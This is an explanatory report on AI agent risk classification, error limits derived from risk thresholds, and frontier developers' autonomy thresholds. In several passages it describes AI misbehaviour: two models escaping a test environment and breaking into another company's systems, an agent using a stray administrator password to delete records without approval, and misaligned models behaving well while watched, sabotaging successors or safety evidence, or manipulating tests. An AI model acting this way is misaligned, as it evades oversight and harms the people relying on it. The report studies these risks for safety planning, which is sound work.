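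The weights can have the same effect. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest, as an example, giving 10% of the total weight to dangers specific to the action, so even the worst score on those dangers would add only ten points.

Narayanan and Nagaraj, who write for banks, multiply instead. Their score for an agent is

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is a rating of the worst harm a wrong output could do, from 1 to 10. A is a rating of autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the total score for the agent's tools, capped at 20. Each tool adds 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it only reads external data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones. The highest possible R is 38. An agent is in the top tier if R is at least 28.5, the middle tier if R is at least 15.2 but lower than that, and the bottom tier otherwise.

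The cap on T stops a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. An agent that indexes documents with 60 read-only tools scores 9.2, which puts it in the bottom tier. A plain sum would have given it 32.

Multiplying by autonomy, though, makes the score depend heavily on human approval. If a person approves every action, A is 1 and R can't exceed 14, so the agent is always in the bottom tier, however much harm it could do. With approval for every action, an agent with an impact of 9 and the maximum tool score gets 13.4. If people review only exceptions, A is 4 and the same agent gets 29.6, which puts it in the top tier. The classification therefore depends on whether the person approving the actions is really checking them.

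### When a single score decides the tier

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), which the Responsible AI Institute published in July 2026, scores twelve dimensions from 1 to 3 and does not let an average hide a severe risk. It is unrelated to Khoo and colleagues' framework, which has the same initials. The table shows the criteria for a 3 and how the company's two systems might score. The scores assume that the assistant can see the database's structure but not the customer records.

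| Dimension | What earns a 3 | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 1 | 2 |
| Decision scope | Decisions for the whole organisation | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous autonomous feedback loops | 1 | 2 |
| Action authority | Full authority to carry out transactions | 1 | 2 |
| System reach | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 1 | 1 |
| Blast radius | Harm across the organisation or to the public | 1 | 3 |
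| Persistence | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading actions | 1 | 3 |
| Control authority | Directing fleets of other agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | Combining data across sessions or by inference | 1 | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Several tools or external routes out | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 14 | 22 |

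A system is low risk if every score is 1, medium risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and high risk if any score is 3. A system at level 5 of the autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues is also high risk, and level 3 or 4 can raise a borderline system from low to medium. The company's assistant is therefore medium risk and its agent is high risk.

Liu and colleagues write that the average helps to separate low from medium risk, but under these rules it never changes the result. If every score is 1, the average is 1, so requiring it to be below 1.5 adds nothing. The average can reach 1.5 only if at least one score is 2 or 3, and that score already makes the system medium or high risk. Apart from the rule about autonomy levels, the highest score determines the tier.

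This leaves few combinations of scores in the lower tiers. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores give 3^12, or 531,441, combinations. Only one is low risk and 4,095 are medium, so the other 99.2% are high. Real systems aren't spread evenly over the combinations, so the share of agents that are high risk may not be 99%. But of the seven types of system in Liu and colleagues' own illustration, four are high risk, three are medium and none is low. Even a knowledge assistant that answers common questions is medium risk, because it remembers the current session and may see internal documents.

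One of the three medium scores, for an agent that makes purchases and payments, also looks too low. The agent gets a 1 for action authority, the score for a system that only reads or advises, but the scheme's rubric gives full transaction authority a 3. Correcting the score makes the agent high risk, which brings the number of high-risk types to five out of seven.

Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their scheme is too restrictive. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that flagging a high-risk property early gives developers time to build safeguards. The first point is good, because a short memory doesn't make an agent safer if it can empty a bank account. The deletion that scored 28 shows what can happen when mild risks offset a severe one.

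But a tier that holds nearly every agent can't help a company decide which to examine first. In the illustration, a decision-support system that only gives advice has a total of 17 and is high risk because it reads regulated data. An autonomous agent that runs business processes has a total of 28 and is in the same tier. Both would need controls such as third-party validation and continuous monitoring, and perhaps board approval.

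Safeguards also have little effect on the tier. Suppose the company's backup tests lower the agent's reversibility score to 2, and the limit of 500 records lowers its blast radius score to 2. Both changes make the loss of customer records less likely or less severe, but the agent stays in the high tier because it still reads customer data.

The scheme is better suited to deciding whether a system needs a proper assessment than to deciding how strict its thresholds should be. For setting thresholds, the twelve scores are more useful than the tier. The agent scores 3 for both data sensitivity and reversibility, so it needs thresholds on leaks and on permanent losses. The company could start by examining agents that score at least 2 on autonomy and 3 on either blast radius or reversibility, because they could do serious harm before anyone steps in.

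### The assistant and the agent under two schemes

The managers can check the result against Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula. The assistant has an impact of 5, which is their benchmark for recommendations to a person with authority to make consequential decisions. It has an autonomy of 1 and no tools, so it scores 3. For the agent, the managers might choose an impact of 8. Its autonomy is 4, because people see only the exceptions. It has one tool for reading the database and another for deleting from it, which give a tool score of 5.5. The agent therefore scores 0.6 × (8 × 4) + 0.4 × 5.5, or 21.4.

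| Scheme | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Medium of three tiers | High |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Bottom of three tiers (3.0) | Middle (21.4) |

Both schemes rank the agent above the assistant, but each system is one tier higher in the first scheme. If the company paid for outside validation only for top-tier systems, the agent would get it under the first scheme but not the second.

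The schemes also respond to different changes. Suppose the engineer starts pasting customer records into the assistant to help it write better commands. Its data sensitivity rises to 3, and Liu and colleagues' rules put it in the high tier alongside the agent. The assistant could now leak those records, but the tier no longer distinguishes a system that can delete the database from one that can't. Narayanan and Nagaraj have no separate score for data, so the assistant stays at 3 unless the managers raise its impact score.

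Suppose instead that the company no longer requires the engineer to approve large deletions. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, the agent's autonomy rises to 5 and its score to 26.2, which is still in the middle tier. In the other scheme, the agent was already high risk. Removing the agent's main safeguard therefore doesn't change its tier in either scheme.

The company also can't tell from either tier whether the agent meets its risk threshold for losing customer records. Narayanan and Nagaraj set their cut-offs at 75% and 40% of the highest possible score, but those percentages don't correspond to any particular amount of harm. An agent scoring just below 28.5 could be well over or well under the company's threshold.

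### Permissions, habits and new tools

A classification is only as accurate as the description of the system it is based on. Managers should score an agent on everything its login permits, including any rights left over from an earlier project, even if they use it for a narrower job. For example, if an agent that deletes old accounts has a database login that can also change payment details, a mistake or an attacker could make it do so. If the score is worse than the managers would like, removing unused rights is often the easiest way to improve it.

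Formal permissions can also differ from what people do. Engin and Hand describe credit-scoring tools that organisations introduced to support decisions. Human reviewers increasingly deferred to the results, so the tools in effect came to make the decisions. Engin and Hand suggest that hospitals track how often clinicians override a diagnostic system. If the company's engineer has not rejected a command in six months, the managers should find out whether the commands were all good or she has stopped reading them.

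Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't show that people approve dangerous ones. But Anthropic takes it as a sign that reviewing can become a habit. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, such a habit could make the difference between the bottom tier and the top one, even though the managers' form would still list a person as approving every action.

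Autonomy can also rise without any new tool or permission. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study which found that new users of Claude Code let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. Anthropic has since made "auto mode", which lets the agent work longer without interruption, the default on several plans. Anthropic found that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, so the change may not have made the agent riskier. But a company that had classified the agent as needing approval for each action would now have the wrong autonomy level on file.

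New tools change the classification more obviously, but managers who look only at the tier can still miss the change. If the company lets its agent email customers, the new tool adds 5 to the tool score in Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula because emails are irreversible. That raises R by only two points, to 23.4, and the agent stays in the middle tier. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the agent is already in the highest tier.

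Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest autonomy level at which an agent may work with a given set of tools in a given environment. The certificate would lapse if the tools or the environment changed, even if the agent's tier stayed the same. The company could apply the same rule to its own classifications.

Combining agents can have the same effect as adding a tool. Each part of ExxonMobil's data-repair system scores 3 for capability, but the whole system scores 4 because together the parts can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start the repair. Zheng and colleagues therefore grade the combined system. Liu and colleagues give a group of agents the highest tier of any member, which would miss a risk that arises only when the agents work together.

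The managers can catch such changes by scoring the whole system again and comparing the individual scores with the earlier ones. Once the agent can email customers, its score for data egress paths rises from 1 to 3. The tier stays the same, but the company now knows it needs a threshold for customer data leaving by email.

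## Deciding what should differ and calculating the limits

The company's managers know which harms their agent could cause, but they still have to decide how much of each harm to accept and whether the agent should have the same risk threshold as the assistant. They could use one threshold for both systems and calculate a different error limit for each, set a stricter threshold for the agent, or refuse to run the most autonomous kind of agent, whatever its estimated risk.

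In this example, all figures about the company are invented. The company backs up its database every night, so it cannot restore records added since the last backup if a command deletes them. The managers will accept an average of 0.1 of these losses a year, or one every ten years. They keep their separate threshold of a 1 in 1,000 chance per year for losing the customer records altogether.

### The same risk threshold for both systems

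The main argument for a single risk threshold is that customers lose the same records whichever system deletes them. Another is that different thresholds can waste money. Suppose the managers allow the assistant 0.1 losses a year but the agent only 0.01. They might then spend £50,000 on reducing the agent's risk by 0.02 losses a year, when £5,000 spent on the assistant would have prevented the same number. Koessler and colleagues argue that thresholds in a common unit, such as deaths or money, let a company hold different risks to the same level and spend consistently on safety. They discuss different types of harm, such as cyberattacks and biological attacks, but the argument also applies to different systems.

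*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades AI developers' safety documents, recommends that one developer state the maximum risk it will accept in each domain, though the limit can be the same in every domain. The developer scored only 4% for setting a risk tolerance. It had promised to bring risks to an "acceptable" level without defining it.

Experts seem less keen on a single threshold. Schuett and colleagues asked whether there should be a single threshold for unacceptable risks, and the average answer was −0.67 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). But the question did not separate using one threshold for every harm from using one for every system, and someone could reject the first and still want the second.

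### A stricter risk threshold for agents

People who want a stricter threshold for agents can argue that harms from agents are less certain, harder to reverse and more likely to happen together.

Feng and colleagues report that scholars consider harms from autonomous AI harder to anticipate, and that accountability for an AI system's actions is becoming harder to trace. The company has years of experience with engineers running commands but only months with an agent, so if it estimates that the agent will cause 0.1 losses a year, the true figure could be 1.

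Agents that share a model are more likely to cause harm at the same time. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, simulated agents that handle customers' requests. They calculated how large a financial buffer each agent would need to cover its recoverable losses 99% of the time. A single agent needed $2,245. In a group of 256 agents that failed independently, the buffer fell to $153 per agent, because few of them failed at once. When the 256 agents shared a model, it was $782 per agent. Nagaraj and Lee assumed the strength of the correlation and describe all their numbers as illustrative. The simulation shows how correlation reduces the benefit of spreading risk, but not how correlated real agents are.

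Suppose a model update makes every copy of the agent misread dates, causing 50 losses in one day. If that happened once in 500 years, the average would be 0.1 losses a year, which is the company's threshold. One loss every ten years gives the same average, but the managers would probably consider 50 losses in a day much worse.

Some regulators deal with this by being stricter about large accidents. Koessler and colleagues give the example of the Dutch nuclear industry, where an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also requires frequent events to have very low consequences. The company could apply the Dutch rule to its own thresholds. If losing all the customer records is 100 times as bad as losing a day's additions, it would have to be 10,000 times less likely. Its threshold would then be one chance in 100,000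 per year instead of one in 1,000.

None of this requires a separate threshold for agents, though. The managers can set stricter thresholds for larger losses and apply them to every system. They can allow for poor estimates by adding a safety margin, and make it larger for the agent. If they also tightened the agent's threshold because its risk was uncertain, they would count that uncertainty twice.

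Other industries set different thresholds for different activities. According to Koessler and colleagues, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter thresholds for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Those thresholds depend on how vulnerable the people are, and vulnerability would also be a reason to treat two uses of the same AI system differently. Thresholds for an accident that kills 1,000 people vary far more. Under a UK threshold for transporting dangerous substances, a likelihood of one in 10,000 is unacceptable, while the limit under a Swiss threshold for fixed installations and tunnels is one in a billion. Since the countries differ as well as the activities, the gap can't show how much stricter a threshold for agents should be.

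A stricter threshold for agents can increase harm. Suppose engineers who delete records by hand cause 0.3 data losses a year. If managers allow an agent only 0.01 and so reject one that would cause 0.1, the engineers keep doing the job and the company loses more data. Koessler and colleagues recommend that where AI adds to an existing risk, a threshold should usually apply to the increase. In this example, the agent would reduce the risk by 0.2 losses a year.

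### Refusing the highest level of autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run new code "beyond predefined constraints". They grade agents by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths, then chooses a tool and its inputs, then decides which step to take next and when to stop. At the top level, it writes new code and runs it.

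Below the top level, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could do things its developers never considered, including getting round a safeguard. This is a serious problem for calculating limits, because managers can estimate how often a permitted action goes wrong but can't do the same for actions nobody has thought of.

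Mitchell and colleagues examined how autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. Greater autonomy increased the risks to privacy, safety and security, but it also brought benefits for efficiency and some other values. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and prefer agents that leave people some control. Some supporters of full autonomy argue that artificial general intelligence, which could help with problems such as climate change and hunger, would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even then. Their evidence comes from product descriptions, industry surveys, news reports and earlier research, so it shows how autonomy could cause harm but not how often it does.

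They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. This is a good reason to have a person check before an irreversible action, but a weaker reason to refuse a whole level of autonomy, because requiring approval for irreversible actions would also provide that check.

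It is also unclear which agents the ban would cover. The company's agent writes and runs database commands, which seems to put it at the top level in Mitchell and colleagues' table. But if the database restricts what those commands can do, the agent does not meet their written definition of that level. The same agent is only at level 4 of 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

The managers could avoid the problem by refusing agents particular powers instead of refusing a level. For example, they could bar all agents from deleting backups or changing their own permissions. They wouldn't need to estimate how often an agent would misuse those powers, and the rule would hold whichever scale they used. The agent could still do its other work, but the managers would need numerical limits for that.

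### How regulators derive limits for engineers

Other industries commonly turn a yearly threshold into a limit on errors. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes how this works in aviation. Engineers decide how critical each function of an aircraft is and work out how often it may fail. The limit of one failure in a billion hours, for example, applies to critical functions such as flight control. The requirements for the aircraft's software follow from those for its functions.

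In nuclear power, the overall goals concern people's health, but an operator can't easily check them from inside a plant, so regulators use limits on events that come earlier in an accident. NRC (1998) describes the frequency of core damage as subsidiary to its numerical health objectives. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that US operators must show that the chance of core damage is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year and the chance of a large release of radioactive material is below one in a million. If a plant were right at the core damage limit, no more than one in 100 cases of core damage could lead to a large release, so the operator has to control both how often core damage occurs and how often it leads to a large release.

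In the company's case too, a model produces a bad command, and then a person either stops it or misses it. The company can reduce its losses by having the model produce fewer bad commands or by having people stop more of them.

Behrens and Özcan also find that in nuclear power and aviation, regulators decide what risk is acceptable and operators must prove they meet the standard. Levy and Perl propose the same division for AI. An authority would make the value judgement, setting an acceptable failure probability and the conditions in which it applies, and engineers would then measure whether the system meets it. The company has no regulator to set its threshold, but its managers can at least choose one before the team that built the agent estimates the risk.

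### Three limits from one threshold

Let T be the risk threshold in losses per year, N the number of occasions per year on which an error could cause a loss, and m the share of errors that get past review. If the system makes an error on a share p of those occasions, the company can expect N × p × m losses a year. Setting this equal to T and solving for p gives the highest error rate that meets the threshold:

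p = T / (N × m)

An error here is an output that would permanently destroy data if it took effect. Unlike the formula for a chain of steps, this one doesn't require errors to be independent, because the average number of errors is the same whether they are spread out or clustered.

The assistant makes 100,000 suggestions a year. If reviewers miss 5% of the bad ones, though they may miss more, the limit is 0.1 / (100,000 × 0.05), or one bad suggestion in 50,000.

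The agent takes 1,000,000 actions a year, and people review almost none of them, so m is close to 1. Any action could go wrong in this way because the agent's database login can delete records. The limit is 0.1 / 1,000,000, or one error in 10 million actions.

The managers then change the agent's permissions so that it can make only 1,000 deletions a year, and a person must approve each one. For its other 999,000 actions, it uses a login that can't delete or overwrite anything. If the approvers also miss 5% of bad actions, the limit is 0.1 / (1,000 × 0.05), or one error in 500 deletions.

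| System | Occasions per year | Errors that get past review | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 100,000 suggestions | 5% | 2×10^-5 (1 in 50,000) |
| Agent without review | 1,000,000 actions | About 100% | 1×10^-7 (1 in 10 million) |
| Agent with approved deletions | 1,000 deletions | 5% | 2×10^-3 (1 in 500) |

All three limits apply to the same model and come from the same threshold of 0.1 losses a year. The unreviewed agent's limit is 200 times stricter than the assistant's, because the agent has ten times as many chances to cause a loss and lacks the reviewers who would catch 95% of its errors. Changing the agent's permissions loosens its limit by a factor of 20,000, making it 100 times looser than the assistant's.

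The limits also depend on how much the company uses each system. If the agent's deletions doubled to 2,000 a year, its limit would fall to one error in 1,000.

Process industries such as chemicals use similar limits. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), their engineers assign safety integrity levels, which set a target failure probability based on how bad a dangerous failure would be. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) explains that the levels measure the probability that a safety function fails when it is needed. For the company's approval step, that probability is 5%. Engineers can measure random failures in hardware, but for software they reach a higher level by using more rigorous development methods. The company would struggle to do the same because it didn't build the model, so it will have to rely more on tests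 and permissions.

### How much the permissions reduce the risk

An error rate per deletion can't be compared directly with an error rate per action, because deletions are more likely than other actions to destroy data. A limit that is 20,000 times looser therefore doesn't mean that the agent is 20,000 times safer. The managers have to estimate losses to see what the change achieved.

Suppose the agent gets one deletion in 1,000 badly wrong. Suppose also that, with its original login, one in a million of its other actions accidentally destroys data, perhaps by overwriting a table it was supposed to copy. The deletions then cause one loss a year, and the other actions cause about one more.

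| Change | Expected losses per year |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Approval for the 1,000 deletions only | 1.05 |
| Restricted login for the other actions only | 1.0 |
| Both | 0.05 |

The risk falls by a factor of 40, and the agent meets the threshold only if the managers make both changes. To get the same result without changing the permissions, they would need a model that made one-fortieth as many of these errors.

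The restricted login would be worth having even if the agent already met the threshold. UK nuclear regulators require operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. Koessler and colleagues explain that this typically means reducing risk until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. A restricted login costs almost nothing, so leaving it out would be hard to justify.

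The calculation assumes that the agent stays within its permissions, so the managers also need a capability threshold. To derive one from their risk threshold, they have to map the routes to harm. Nobody can map every route, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few important ones.

At the company, one such route is for an agent to find an administrator's password and delete records without approval. The managers might reserve half of the threshold, 0.05 losses a year, for this. If one in ten such incidents destroys data, they can accept one incident every two years. With a million actions a year, that is one in 2 million actions. A model that uses a stray password even occasionally in tests does so far more often than that, so the managers should remove such passwords or choose another model. This leaves half of the threshold for approved deletions, so the limit on errors also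 halves, to one in 1,000.

This derivation includes the probability of each step. Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies mostly ask whether a model's abilities could cause large-scale harm and ignore how likely that harm is, which can make capability thresholds too strict. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds scored 0.70 among people outside the private sector but −0.08 among those in it.

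The assistant and the agent may also have to share the threshold, because if each may cause 0.1 losses a year, the company could have 0.2 in total. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical model for monitoring AI risk, divides the permitted probability of failure equally among three components and all future time steps. An equal split is easy to apply when there is no reason to favour one part, but it may not be efficient. If the assistant can easily meet a stricter limit, the company might give it 0.02 and the agent 0.08.

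US rocket launches once had separate risk limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, according to Koessler and colleagues. The industry replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. This is close to the old total of 90, but it lets an operator with little toxic risk accept more risk from debris.

### Adding a safety margin

If the managers use their best guess for each number, they may be too optimistic. Suppose they think the approvers miss 5% of bad deletions, but consider 2% and 20% just as plausible. The average of the three is 9%, which is higher than the middle guess because 20% is further from 5% than 2% is. With 9%, the formula gives a limit of one error in 900 deletions, compared with one in 500 with 5%. NRC (1999) says its safety goals implicitly account for uncertainty in this way, because they apply to the mean of the probability distribution.

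Multiplying averages can also understate the risk when several things go wrong together. Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is bad and approvers miss 5% overall, which gives 0.05 losses a year. Now suppose 100 of the year's 1,000 deletions happen in busy weeks after a model update, when 0.55% are bad and tired approvers miss 23%. For the other 900, only 0.05% are bad and approvers miss 3%. The overall averages are the same, but the expected losses are now 0.14 a year, which is above the company's threshold.

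Nagaraj and Lee found a similar effect in their simulation. An attack on an agent made harmful actions more likely, harder to undo and further-reaching, all at once. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775, about 2.1 times as much.

Uncertainty about the approvers makes the limit 1.8 times stricter, and the busy weeks make it 2.8 times stricter, so together they justify a margin of about a factor of five. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin when the harm is more consequential and irreversible. Nobody can restore the data, so the managers might round the margin up to ten, which would make the agent's limit one error in 5,000 deletions.

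For the assistant, a factor of two might be enough, because the company has years of records on how its engineers use suggestions. Its limit would then be one error in 100,000 suggestions. The agent gets the larger margin for reasons the managers can check. If a year of records showed that approvers reliably catch 95% of bad deletions even in busy weeks, the managers could reduce the agent's margin.

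Too large a margin could lead the managers to reject an agent that meets the threshold, and the engineers would then keep doing the work by hand and causing 0.3 losses a year. Koessler and colleagues describe this trade-off between wrongly rejecting an acceptable risk and wrongly accepting an unacceptable one.

Besides setting a stricter limit, the company can allow for uncertainty by adding safeguards. The NRC uses "defense-in-depth", which means several successive measures to prevent or reduce damage. The company could back up its database every hour instead of every night, so that a bad deletion could destroy at most an hour's additions. The backups would help even if the managers had badly misjudged the approvers.

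None of these methods prevents people from choosing convenient numbers. If the team that built the agent claimed that approvers miss only 1% of bad deletions, the limit before the margin would loosen from one error in 500 to one in 100, although the agent would be no safer. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and suggest involving more assessors, including outsiders. They would let risk thresholds inform decisions, but not settle them, as long as estimates remain unreliable.

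### Where a single number fails

The company's threshold covers one kind of loss, but its agent may also be able to leak customer data and make payments. Nagaraj and Lee argue against combining such risks into a single score because no defensible exchange rate exists between a leaked record, a lost dollar and a breach of the rules. A combined score would let the company offset more leaks with fewer bad payments, which wouldn't help the customers whose data had leaked.

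They propose a separate limit for each kind of harm, plus a hard limit on irreversible catastrophes:

ES(X_k) ≤ B_k for every kind of harm k, and P(irreversible catastrophe) ≤ ε

X_k is the amount of harm of kind k in one session, B_k is the most the organisation will accept, and ε is the highest acceptable probability of a catastrophe. ES stands for expected shortfall, which in the example is the average harm in the worst 1% of sessions.

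They use the average cost of the worst 1% of sessions because other measures can miss rare disasters. In their simulation without safeguards, 99% of sessions cost less than about $17,000, but the worst 1% averaged about $166,000. As they added review and made more actions reversible, the first figure fell below their $2,500 limit, but the average for the worst 1% stayed above it because some payments were large and irreversible.

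A hard limit of one catastrophe per 1,000 sessions would allow an agent that handles a million sessions a year to cause 1,000 catastrophes a year. Even with review, the simulated agent would have caused about 660. The company avoids this problem by basing its limits on losses per year, as long as it recalculates them when the agent does more work.

Nagaraj and Lee also prove that, under certain assumptions, no amount of review or reversibility can replace prevention. In their example, a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.59% of sessions. That is enough to fill about 59% of the worst 1% of sessions, so those sessions must cost at least about $29,700 on average, far above the $2,500 limit. The only way to meet the limit is to make the catastrophic action impossible in nearly every case.

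The proof assumes that review can't stop the irreversible action. This is reasonable when people check a log afterwards, but the company's approvers check deletions before they happen. Nagaraj and Lee count it as prevention when an irreversible action is sent through a separate process with its own authorisation, so a well-designed approval step could qualify. It would still let some errors through. With a 5% miss rate, approval is enough to keep small losses below 0.1 a year, but the managers may not want to rely on it to protect all their customer records.

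A separate hard limit isn't always necessary. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's solutions, the limit on financial losses required the organisation to block 99% of the catastrophic actions, while the hard limit alone would have required only 90%. This worked because the catastrophe had been given a monetary value. The leak of a customer's medical history has no obvious monetary value, so a limit on financial losses might do little to prevent it.

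Nagaraj and Lee suggest that different people should set different limits. The finance department would set the limit for money, the head of security the limit for data, and the compliance team the limit for rule breaches. Only a risk committee or the board could accept more of one harm in return for less of another. The board, the lawyers or a regulator would set the hard limits, which nobody could trade away. At the company, the board might decide that no agent can ever have a login that deletes backups, even if the finance department shows that the agent would save money and the engineers show that it has never made a mistake.

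## Setting thresholds for catastrophic risk from autonomous systems

The company with the database could calculate its limits because its engineers had lost records before and its managers could count how often. The developers of the most advanced models also need thresholds for harms that have never happened. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

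Nobody can count catastrophic events of this kind, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set thresholds on what a model can do and sometimes on how people use it. All three have found it hard to fit autonomy into these thresholds. OpenAI's approach had its hardest test in July 2026, when two of the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

### Why past failures can't supply the number

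Suppose a regulator will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a developer's agents cause a catastrophe. (The figure is invented.) If the true chance is p every year, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below the limit, the regulator needs so many quiet years that a developer right at the limit would have only a 5% chance of achieving them. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

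n ≈ 3 / p

which is about 30,000 years. Ten similar developers would produce the evidence ten times as fast, but that still leaves 3,000 years. Three quiet years rule out only a yearly chance above 63%.

Models also change much faster than this evidence builds up, so a good record for last year's model does little to show that next year's will be safe. A record without incidents may only mean that agents have not had the opportunity to cause harm. A misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might behave well while it has little access and people watch it closely.

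AI developers could instead set thresholds for earlier events, such as an agent leaving its test environment, much as nuclear regulators limit core damage. But nobody has a good estimate of how often an escaped agent would go on to kill thousands of people.

Developers therefore rely on capability thresholds based on possible routes to disaster. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The route to harm must be plausible, and tests must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, impossible to cause in the same way with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI then sets two levels. A model at "High" makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, so it needs safeguards before release. A model at "Critical" could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development.

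Autonomy is difficult to fit into this scheme because it is hard to measure and does no harm by itself, but makes other abilities more dangerous. In 2025 OpenAI split up its single category for model autonomy. It gave self-improvement its own thresholds and made "long-range autonomy" a research category, which has no threshold, because it did not consider its account of the risk mature enough.

### Anthropic's threshold for sabotage

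Anthropic, by contrast, includes reliance and access in the threshold. The table of thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July) has a column headed "Capability or usage threshold". Two of the four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two concern autonomy.

One of these thresholds covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. A system crosses it when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals by itself. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

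Suppose a developer uses one copy of a model to draft marketing emails and another to write most of the code for training the next model and help run its safety tests. Only the second copy could plausibly cross the threshold, since it could tamper with its successor or with the evidence about whether that successor is safe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used heavily inside AI companies, and later perhaps to systems in government.

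This threshold captures something that a test of the model alone would miss. But it does not define "highly", "extensive" or "moderate" numerically, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same system has crossed it. Anthropic partly makes up for this by requiring only that sabotage be plausible, so the developer does not have to wait for signs that the system would attempt it.

Anthropic's main response is a promise to publish reports every three to six months describing its systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It recommends that every leading developer go further and make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, the developer could simply argue that its systems aren't capable of it. For more capable systems, the developer would probably need restricted access, code review, monitoring and evidence that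 the model has no tendency to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, partly because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests.

### Two numerical tests for automated research

Anthropic's other autonomy threshold concerns AI that automates research, especially research on AI itself. If models improved their successors quickly enough, other dangers could arrive before anyone had prepared for them. A model crosses this threshold if it meets either of two tests.

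Under the cost test, Anthropic's models cross the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of 5. If those employees cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), the models would have to be able to do all their work for $5 billion a year or less. Being able to do 90% of the work would not be enough, however little the models cost.

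The pace test is met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and two other conditions hold. The doubling is measured against progress without significant help from AI, both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and it must seem likely that continuing the trend would accelerate progress further. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Two such years bring an 81-fold improvement, so the pace has doubled when a single year brings that much.

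In July, Anthropic added that a model crosses the threshold only if overall progress actually speeds up. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a third of its old pace without AI tools, and that the tools triple it. The pace is then unchanged, so the model does not cross the threshold, even though two thirds of the progress now depends on AI. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. That makes sense for a threshold about runaway progress, but a company in this position would rely heavily on its models, so the sabotage threshold would matter more.

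OpenAI and Google also have thresholds for automated research. OpenAI's is its Critical level for self-improvement, from April 2025. Google's come from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026.

| Developer | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All its research scientists and engineers, for up to five times the cost | Twice the pace without significant AI help |
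| OpenAI | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google | Any team of its researchers improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates |

If AI made research run at three times its 2024 pace, Anthropic's threshold could apply, but OpenAI's speed test would not be met. Google would have to decide whether three times was substantial. An outsider can see from the numbers that the companies disagree, but not which of them is right, because none derives its threshold from a stated level of acceptable risk.

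### From fixed safety levels to arguments

Anthropic's earlier policies prescribed specific controls for each of several "AI Safety Levels". A model that reached a given capability threshold needed the controls of the matching level. The 2024 version retained Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

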